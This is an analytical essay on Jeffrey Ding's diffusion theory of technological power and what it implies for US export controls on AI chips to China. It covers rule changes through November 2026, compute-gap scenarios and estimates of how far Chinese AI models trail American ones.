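# What the Diffusion View of National Advantage Implies for Chip Export Controls and AI Strategy

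## What does the diffusion view of national advantage claim?

The diffusion view of national advantage holds that a country gains lasting economic power from a new technology, such as electricity or artificial intelligence (AI), more by spreading it through its own economy than by inventing it or making the most advanced version. Its main proponent is Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, who set it out in a peer-reviewed article, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), and in the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground*, Ding said that leadership in an industrial revolution is less about "the most brilliant Silicon Valleys" than about robust channels for diffusion.

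The theory bears on American policy toward China. The United States has tried to keep a frontier lead, the time by which its best AI models are ahead of China's. It also restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to China and some other countries (the chip controls). If broad adoption decides which country gains the advantage in the long run, a frontier lead may be worth less than its defenders suppose, and money for training ordinary engineers may be worth more. Ding draws roughly that conclusion. Whether it follows depends on the theory's scope, which is narrower than the policy debate often assumes.

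### General-purpose technologies and the capacity to use them

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries can use and improve. (Economists call it a GPT, a term unrelated to OpenAI's models of that name.) Electricity is the usual example, along with the steam engine and the computer. In *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, a 2024 podcast interview from the Economic Innovation Group, Ding gave a quick way to distinguish such a technology from a merely important one. Advances in AI will change how companies design and build electric vehicles, while advances in electric vehicles do little for AI. Patent citations give a rough measure of the same difference. Patents that cite machine-learning patents come from a much wider range of technical fields than those that cite biotechnology patents.

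Such measures matter because the theory is of little use to a government that can recognize a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international politics at Tufts University, raised this objection in Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a roundtable on the book. He wrote that if green technologies ended up in wider use than AI, the institutions needed to spread them would probably differ too. Ding replied that patent data make it possible to roughly identify general-purpose technologies before their full effects arrive. The objection is weaker for AI than it would have been for nanotechnology, which many people 20 years ago expected to transform the economy, because AI already has a visibly wide range of uses.

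Ding distinguishes two national abilities that rankings of scientific power tend to merge. Innovation capacity is a country's ability to produce advances that are new to the world. Diffusion capacity is its ability to adopt and spread advances, whatever their origin. For example, a country shows innovation capacity if one of its laboratories trains the first AI model that reads X-rays as well as a radiologist. If district hospitals in another country are using such a model daily sooner, that country shows greater diffusion capacity.

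In Ding's account, adoption matters so much because even rich countries invent only part of what they use. In *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Ding cited an estimate that knowledge from abroad accounts for 93 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital) in high-income countries. That estimate pools many countries, most of them small, and probably overstates the foreign share for an economy as large as America's. Ding also cited a study in which measures of how widely information about new products circulated tracked later productivity more closely than research spending and patenting did.

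A country has what Ding calls a diffusion deficit when its diffusion capacity falls well below its innovation capacity. Ding's essay *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) illustrates this with the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. The Soviets launched the first satellite, and by 1970 they spent a larger share of national product on research than any other country and produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. Yet the Soviet Union ranked first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them in a comparison across nine fields of technology. In 1969 the Central Intelligence Agency could find no major branch of Soviet industry where the average technology in use matched American or West European levels. By the 1970s productivity growth had slowed, and Western assessments of the Soviet Union as a rising technological giant looked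 badly wrong. Ding sees a similar deficit in China today, but that claim needs separate evidence.

Ding attributes the difference between countries mainly to skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, training programs, standards and university-industry links that produce many competent users of a technology. One example is the American land-grant universities. In the Stanford HAI interview *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), Ding explained that the Morrill Act created them in every state to spread expertise in the mechanical arts, and that many set up technical programs for engineers. In Britain's industrial revolution, skill infrastructure included night lectures at mechanics' institutes, and in the computer age it meant computer science degrees.

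In Drezner and colleagues' roundtable, reviewers Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen objected that Ding does not specify in advance which arrangements work, which risks judging a training system effective simply because adoption followed. Ding accepted that the book leaves this open and answered that the function of these arrangements has stayed constant even as their form changed. That is a fair defense of the history, but it gives little help to an official choosing between training programs now.

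### From invention to national power

The theory links an invention to national power through several steps, and electricity illustrates most of them. A broadly useful technology appears and keeps improving, but at first it changes little. When factory owners adopted electric power, they replaced the central steam engine with an electric dynamo but kept the shafts and belts that drove the machines, and efficiency hardly improved.

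The technology also needs complements, meaning the other inventions and the skills without which it has little effect. Electricity needed central generating stations, steam turbines and utilities. It also needed people who understood it and a different kind of factory, in which each machine had its own source of power and the layout no longer had to follow a central shaft. General-purpose technologies have tended to bring new engineering disciplines with them, as electrification brought electrical engineering and the computer brought computer science. A discipline turns the know-how of a few specialists into standard practice that an average engineer can learn, which makes the technology easier for every later adopter to adopt. Ding therefore holds that "ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors" matter most when the goal is wide adoption.

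In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Ding said that revolutionary technologies have often taken four or five decades to spread through society and have their full effect. Over that period, adoption moves from the leading firms to small and medium-sized ones, and from one industry to the next.

The country that adopts new technology more widely then has faster productivity growth than its rivals, and for longer. Other sources of growth fade. China, for example, grew for decades on a large young workforce and migration from farms to cities, and Ding expects both to contribute less from now on. In the long run, productivity determines which economy is both large and advanced. Economic strength then brings other kinds of power, because a rich country can pay for armed forces and its success earns it a reputation that makes others want to copy it.

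The delay between a technology's arrival and its effect on productivity is well supported. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom came only in the 1990s. The link from skills to adoption is harder to isolate because, as Ding acknowledges, vested interests and the reorganization of firms also affect the pace. Ding prefers to study skills partly because they are easier to compare across industries.

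Ding told Stanford HAI that if AI takes as long as earlier technologies did to affect national productivity, the effect might not appear until some four decades after the deep-learning advances of the 2010s. A handful of earlier technologies is weak evidence for such a precise prediction, and none of them could help design its own successor, as AI now does. Ding has called it reasonable to argue that this could shorten the timetable, but still expects AI to spread slowly.

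### The leading-sector view

Ding set out to replace the older leading-sector view, in which power goes to the country that dominates the new industries of its day. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Drezner's description of the historical route to hegemony as a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors." On this view, a country that pioneers an industry such as cotton textiles or industrial chemicals earns monopoly returns on its exports while competitors are still learning, and grows quickly as the industry grows. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund, writes that Ding attributes long-run growth to broad adoption across many sectors rather than dominance in a few.

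A government that applies the leading-sector view to AI will focus on AI companies, their market share and their breakthroughs. It will fund elite research, compete for star scientists and try to stop its best technology from leaking out. On the diffusion view, most of the gain comes later, in businesses such as insurers and machine shops that buy what the AI companies sell, so governments should train a broad pool of engineers and help small firms learn from advanced ones. In 2022, Ding complained that Washington and Beijing had both organized their AI policy around the leading-sector model.

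The historical support comes mainly from three contests for economic leadership. France also produced many major inventions during Britain's industrial revolution, but the British machinists and engineers who put iron machinery to work across the economy were on average more technically literate. Between 1870 and 1914, Germany led in chemistry, and American students went there for their doctorates, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through industries as different as sewing machines and bicycles. By 1907, according to figures Ding uses, American machine intensity (roughly, the machinery in use per worker) was more than double that of Britain or Germany. On the leading-sector view, Japan should have become the economic leader, because in the 1980s it held large shares of the world market in consumer electronics and key semiconductor components. But computers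 spread less widely through Japan's economy than through America's, and Japanese productivity stalled below the American level in the 1990s.

Japan is the most informative of these cases, because the two theories predict different outcomes for it, and also the most disputed. David Kang, a scholar of international relations, objected in Drezner and colleagues' roundtable that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States and that its leaders put off economic reform for decades. Ding answered that the challenge was real, since in the early 1990s Japan's output per head reached about 85 percent of the American figure and its total output 71 percent. These figures address the objection about size, but they do not show that slow computerization did more than failed reform to end the catch-up, and Ding told ChinaTalk that fiscal and monetary policy were among the causes. A statistical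 chapter in the book covers many more countries, but it tests the link between software-engineering skills and computerization, so the evidence that computerization leads to national power still comes from the few large cases.

### Limits of the theory

Ding says explicitly that this is a theory of long-run economic growth. In the February 2023 testimony, Ding said it has less bearing on prestige, control over global supply chains and military power, where analysts may be right to put innovation first. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding's testimony to the Senate intelligence committee that September, repeats these limits for AI in particular. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a think tank on trade policy, Ding added that the book does not fully explain Britain's rise. It examines how technology enabled Britain to take the economic lead, if technology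 drove that rise.

These limits matter for the chip controls because the US government justifies the controls chiefly by national security. A rule that denied a rival's army some decisive capability for five years could achieve its purpose without affecting economic growth over forty years. The theory still partly applies to military affairs. Ding points out that an army can be the first to field an advanced system but slow to adopt it throughout its branches. Economic strength also eventually turns into military strength, but this takes decades, so the theory gives little guidance about a conflict in the next few years.

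Ding also concedes that innovation capacity and diffusion capacity often go together. The country that pioneers a method has a head start in adopting it widely, and outsiders struggle to absorb a new technique without its developers' unwritten know-how. In many cases, then, countries would rank much the same by patents as by adoption. The theory's predictions are distinctive only where the two rankings differ. Proof that adoption is important is therefore not by itself an argument against defending a frontier lead, because the lead may help American firms adopt AI sooner.

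### Three meanings of "diffusion"

Policy debate uses the word "diffusion" for three different things, and a few technical terms help distinguish them. Compute is the processing power of AI chips. Developers need it for training and inference. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its answers. Inference is running the trained model to serve users. Some companies keep their parameters private and sell access to the model. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify.

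In Ding's theory, diffusion means the spread of a technology through a country's own firms, public bodies and households. If an Ohio parts supplier starts using AI to inspect its welds, that counts as diffusion in the United States, even if the model is Chinese.

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion was a U.S. Commerce Department export regulation. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the January 2025 rule revised the controls on advanced chips, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, and set country allocations for chip exports, measured in processing performance. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced in the Bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)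 that it would withdraw the rule. Because the rule governed the spread of chips and models abroad, its withdrawal does not show whether American firms are adopting AI.

Other writers use "diffusion" to mean the success of American or Chinese products in foreign markets. In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Osaji (2026) argues that Beijing wants its systems to be widely used internationally and so favors models that are cheap, open-weight and easy to export. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, treats this as a separate race from those for frontier capabilities and domestic diffusion. A country could win customers abroad while its own factories changed slowly. Foreign sales bring in revenue and perhaps influence, but the productivity gains in Ding's causal chain come from a country's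 own use of a technology. When a Brazilian firm makes good use of a Chinese open-weight model, it raises productivity in Brazil.

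## What are US chip controls meant to achieve, and how have they changed?

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, under two presidents and with several changes of direction. The officials behind the controls expected a lead in frontier AI to bring military and economic power, so their thinking is closer to the leading-sector view than to Ding's. They reasoned that with fewer advanced chips, Chinese firms would have less compute and build weaker models, and China would therefore gain less military and economic strength from AI.

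### The case for a frontier lead

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the aim of the controls in September 2022. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the chip controls were always mainly a way to limit the AI systems China could build, because such systems need rapidly growing amounts of compute. OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and by 2030 a leading model could need millions.

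In the Trump administration this reasoning has competed with a more commercial one. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration described denying adversaries advanced compute as a matter of national security. That same month, officials agreed to resume sales of an Nvidia chip to China. David Feith, who worked on technology at the National Security Council early in Trump's second term, calls compute China's main chokepoint and complains that policy and enforcement have drifted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also pressed for stricter enforcement.

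Restricting chips opens a compute gap (the ratio of AI compute available to US firms to that available to Chinese firms) only if China cannot make enough chips itself or get them some other way. The strategy's supporters have strong figures on manufacturing. Feith cites an estimate that Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of its B300 chips in 2026, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year, even on generous assumptions about its factories. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also described the shortage of advanced chips as a major constraint.

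The next step, that more compute yields better models, is less certain. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that was comparable to OpenAI's o1 and had needed a fraction of the compute. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* recounts that the release encouraged people who believed better algorithms had made huge stocks of the best chips unnecessary. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated a group of countries around the G7 as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but only at parity with China in AI models. Supporters of the controls can reply that Chinese developers had been renting American chips abroad, and that a method for saving compute also helps whoever has more of it. Both replies have some force, but by that rating the group's lead in chips had not yet produced a comparable lead in models.

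A country can turn better models into national power only if its lead lasts long enough to use and its institutions are able to use it. The Commerce Department has concentrated on military dangers. It lists weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation as possible uses of advanced models in the preamble to its November 2026 rule. Ding's theory of long-run growth conflicts more with the expectation that a frontier lead will bring lasting economic advantage than with the concern about military dangers.

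Companies disagree about how urgent the controls are. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specializes in China, contrasts Anthropic's position with that of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese model developers, argues that the United States has a limited time to use its compute lead before AI can build its own successors. It also argues that the United States can risk slowing its own frontier development for safety only if China slows too. Huang, whose company would sell more chips under looser rules, argues that tighter controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American compute.

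### The Biden rules

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, anywhere in China. The rule also covered goods for use in Chinese supercomputers and machines for making advanced chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Washington was trying to limit China's ability to make advanced chips as well as buy them.

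Under the first controls, whether a chip needed a license depended partly on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia designed versions of its chips for Chinese customers that exchanged data more slowly and so stayed outside the controls. In October 2023 the department dropped that test and relied on processing performance, including performance relative to a chip's size. It kept the license requirement for all of China, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains, and extended it to more countries through which chips might reach Chinese buyers. Nvidia then designed the H20, which did arithmetic too slowly to fall under the new limits but had fast memory that made it useful for inference.

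More restrictions followed in December 2024 and the first weeks of 2025. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a series of rules on chips, chipmaking equipment and related technology that spanned the change of administration.

The most ambitious control was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025, which extended licensing requirements worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* lists exceptions that let 18 allies and partners receive advanced chips without individual licenses. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained excluded, and the rest could import limited amounts of compute. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could also apply for a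 single authorization to build data centers abroad. The Framework therefore aimed to manage where large amounts of compute accumulated, even in countries with which the United States had no dispute.

### Reversals under Trump

The Trump administration dropped the Framework in May 2025, after protests from industry and American partners. It promised a replacement but had not settled what that would be. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that companies were left unsure which parts of the department's earlier guidance still applied.

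Policy on the H20 changed direction twice within a few months. In the spring of 2025 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that Nvidia was about to ship more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, to ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies. The government imposed a license requirement in April. In July it told Nvidia it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from H20 sales to China. Because the H20 was better suited to inference than to training, the dispute was partly about whether the controls should limit how widely China could run its models, as well as how good those models were.

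That September the department issued a rule that also applied its restrictions on blacklisted firms to their affiliates. In November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with Beijing, and it has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). Controls are a less dependable way to preserve a lead if the government can trade them away for concessions on other matters.

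In December 2025 Trump went further than the H20 decision by saying Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip just below the American frontier, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. Officials now consider license applications for these chips case by case, instead of presuming they will deny them. Under the text in the Federal Register, the exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply and that production for China will not take factory capacity from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips.

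According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, and the buyer must guard against unauthorized remote use. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Washington raised tariffs on the same class of chips at the same time. Chips bound for China must enter the United States for testing, so the government can collect its share through the tariff.

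The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the change as a move from strict exclusion toward managed access. How much this change weakens the controls depends on how many chips are sold. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that maximum sales would raise China's total processing power more than 250 percent above its projected 2026 level. With 280,000 H200s, DeepSeek alone could match the capacity that Colossus 2, a giant American data center, had in March. These are upper limits, and actual sales could be far smaller because, as Rhodium observes, Beijing is trying to do without American chips.

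### Megaspeed and the renting of chips

The early rules mostly governed where a chip went, so a Chinese company that could not lawfully import chips could still rent time on them in a third country. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would allow the Commerce Department to control remote use of chips as it controls their shipment. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it among bills to come in December. By August, the department was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the gap in the rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

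The subject then became urgent because of a scandal involving Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that supplied Nvidia computing power to customers in Asia. In 2024, American investigators opened an inquiry into whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department later paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department, and that it delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months despite pressure from Bessent.

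In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former chief executive of Megaspeed whom American intelligence reportedly suspected of being a Chinese asset. Elon Musk and David Sacks, who both advise Trump on technology, cast doubt on the espionage story. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on November 23 and said, after hearing from senior government officials, that his return posed no national security risk. Several investigations were still open, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026).

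On the same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers now need a license to sell them advanced chips. The department cited a significant risk of diversion. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The listing came more than two years after the investigation began.

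The department had released its rule on remote access a week earlier, days before Trump was to leave for a meeting with Xi Jinping. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. The August review suggests that the scandal affected the timing more than the idea. The authorship was unusual. By the department's own account, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.)

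### What the November 2026 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the renting of advanced chips by regulating the chips themselves. A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer them if it knows they are destined for a data center that will supply significant compute to Chinese firms. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rule also covers a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. News reports differed on what the rule restricts. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) presents it as a limit on chip sales, while Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) describes a limit on remote use.

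The obligation continues after delivery. If a data center in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and a year later rents most of them to a Chinese AI developer, the owner or operator then needs a license, even though the chips have not moved. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days from November 19, 2026, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions." This last requirement may be the hardest to enforce, because Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable.

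The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's arithmetic speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, a tiny fraction of a leading AI data center. If several sites are linked to work as one, operators must count their combined compute.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use advanced factories in third countries, and it formally repeals most of the 2025 Framework.

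The rule does not cover all renting. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users. It also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, because they are not exported, and Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centers there and use them from abroad. Officials will judge applications case by case, so this administration or a later one could license large rentals without changing the rule.

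### How much compute gets through

Of the two kinds of leakage, smuggling is illegal, but renting chips abroad was generally legal until November 2026, even though it defeated much of the purpose of the controls.

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China through smuggling and other diversion. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts for each chip with its supporting equipment, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips. The estimate draws on private data and on trade statistics, which are suggestive but imprecise because countries record the origin of goods differently and the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. In a separate report published alongside *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, The Information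 linked Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. The two figures may overlap, so adding them could count some chips twice.

If Chinese developers built good models partly with diverted or rented American chips, their success is stronger evidence that the government enforced its rules poorly than that compute doesn't matter. If the government had enforced the controls as written, the compute gap could have been much wider than it was.

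### Rhodium's scenarios to 2030

Rhodium has estimated how wide the gap could become between the AI compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms, whether they own it or rent it. In one scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute as long as they go through the big American cloud providers. In the other, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licenses for H200 sales. For each scenario, Rhodium also varies how fast China expands its own chip production. It considers ending smuggling and unregulated renting a precondition for a coherent policy of either kind.

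| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium expects American compute in 2027 to be 6 times what is available to Chinese firms, or 12 times under strict enforcement. If the American total is about the same either way, this implies that roughly half of the compute Chinese firms would have without strict enforcement would come through channels that Washington could close. Strict enforcement would therefore have a large effect within a year or so, if it worked as well as the scenario assumes.

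By 2030, the gap depends at least as much on Chinese production as on US enforcement. For any given level of Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves a wider gap than a transactional policy. But strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth leaves the same fivefold gap as a transactional policy with slow growth. If strict controls caused Chinese production to grow quickly, they might widen the US advantage for several years without improving it permanently. Rhodium's figures do not show whether strict controls would speed up Chinese production.

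Rhodium thinks the most likely course is a muddled one between the two scenarios. Washington would commit to neither, because of fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House, while Beijing would continue to build up its own chip industry.

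## Why do diffusion theorists doubt the controls?

Rhodium's scenarios estimate how wide a compute gap Washington could maintain, but diffusion theorists doubt that such a gap is worth much. In *The Innovation Fallacy*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, Ding (2024) complained that American policymakers were preoccupied with keeping advanced technology from leaking to China, whether by refusing visas to Chinese graduate students or by restricting the chips used to train large models. Ding argued that earlier industrial revolutions showed that no country can keep a foundational innovation to itself, so an American attempt to deny China AI altogether would not work.

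### The argument in five premises

Most of the essay is a case for adoption, and it mentions the chip controls only briefly. A full argument against them needs five premises, each of which supports a different conclusion:

1. No country can monopolize a foundational technology. An attempt to shut China out of AI will therefore fail, though an attempt to delay China might still succeed.
2. The economic gains come from adoption in many industries, over decades. A lead in training models therefore adds little to long-run growth by itself.
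3. Controls buy only a temporary lead. If adoption is also slow, they bring little lasting economic advantage.
4. The costs of controls grow with time, as the list of restricted goods lengthens, allies tire and the target adapts. Even controls that start well should therefore stay narrow or have an end date.
5. Controls draw attention away from adoption. They therefore have a cost even when they work.

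Ding's essay contains the premises about monopoly and adoption. It also contains a version of the distraction premise, since Ding describes Washington as "fixated on dominating innovation cycles in leading sectors" when it should be helping AI spread at home. The essay does not argue that the lead will be temporary or that the costs will grow. Those premises come mainly from research on Cold War export controls. Someone can accept Ding's account of economic growth and still disagree with those two premises.

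Ding also thinks chips matter. In the September 2023 Senate testimony, Ding said that a shortage of advanced semiconductors was slowing Chinese developers. Ding and Jenny Xiao had identified 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia chips and only three trained on Chinese ones. Ding expected the American lead in AI to last but doubted that it would decide the economic contest.

In an interview with Johanna Costigan for the online magazine ChinaFile, Ding extended the argument to military power. Ding said the Biden administration was too preoccupied with keeping its lead in innovation capacity. If AI follows the history of military electrification, its largest effects on armed forces will take decades to appear as it spreads through logistics, decryption, targeting and intelligence. This argument relies on an analogy with one earlier technology, so it is weaker than the economic one. It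 also gives little reassurance about a capability such as automated hacking, which an attacker could use soon after a new model appears.

### Failing, backfiring and distracting

Critics often combine the claims that the controls fail, that they backfire and that they distract. These claims need different evidence, and they do not all lead to the same policy.

Controls fail if China obtains the chips anyway or builds good models without them. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, published by the London think tank Chatham House in April 2026, makes this claim, citing smuggling through third countries and better algorithms that let developers do more with less compute. Yet Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, and it recommends further controls, such as compute thresholds for training, limits on who may query advanced models and at what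 scale, and identity checks for cloud customers. It objects to relying on chip controls alone. It also points to the growing importance of adoption, which is a reason to care less about whether the controls work but does not show that they fail.

Controls can backfire by leaving China stronger than it would otherwise have been. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in June 2026 that the controls had caused China some friction but had also accelerated its drive for self-sufficiency and strengthened competing AI ecosystems. To test this, analysts have to estimate how fast Chinese chipmaking would have grown without the controls. Ding said in the ChinaFile interview that exaggerated assessments of Chinese technology could also make policy backfire by encouraging containment measures that hurt both countries, much as American fears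 of a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist fed an arms race with the Soviet Union. This could happen even if Chinese chipmaking never improved.

The distraction claim is about American priorities. Klaassen and McDonald (2026) come closest to making it in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, a Stimson Center essay. They argue that Western leaders are fixated on building ever-larger models and neglect deployment, and they cite Ding's book in support. But they criticize the race for better models more than the chip controls. They call semiconductors China's "principal constraint," so they could support keeping the controls without contradicting themselves. They also think China may be years ahead in deployment, whereas Ding judged in a 2024 essay that the United States was well placed to spread AI through its economy.

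The first two claims partly conflict. If Chinese companies can easily get Nvidia chips, they have little reason to buy worse ones from Huawei, so controls that fail completely should not backfire much. Some companies might still switch because they fear stricter rules later. The distraction claim is independent of both, because even controls that worked perfectly could distract officials from adoption.

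### How far ahead is the United States?

The gap between American and Chinese models directly tests the monopoly premise. Some experts put the United States three years or more ahead when the first controls took effect in October 2022, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). In 2023, Ding and two co-authors still wrote that China trailed in language models by years rather than months.

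Later estimates of the gap are much smaller. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

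For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, America's AI lead over China seemed almost gone. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had beaten the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of software that users see). Chow wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks.

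By December the Americans appeared to have pulled away again. Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked 12th on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with 47 points against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the change came from the index, since the same Kimi model had ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis revised its tests in October. But Qi, who runs an AI business in China, thinks the new version is fairer because it gives more weight to real software engineering, scientific research and questions that developers cannot see in advance.

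CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 also suggest that private tests reveal a wider gap than public ones. On one public set of competition math problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test that required rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A company that only needs a model to answer routine questions might not notice the difference, but one that wants it to complete a long programming job unaided probably would.

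The highest recent estimate is a forecast by Ahmed (2026), who warned in late November in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. That gap would be well within the range Epoch has recorded since 2023. There are signs of delay, however. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the companies' plans who say that Z.ai missed its November target for its next flagship model. They also say that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to compute abroad.

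Apart from chips, Z.ai was delayed partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have recently become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Chinese developers have relied partly on this method. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated ways of doing it. Distillation supports Ding's premise because it allows capability to cross borders without any hardware. But a developer that depends on it needs someone else to build the better model first.

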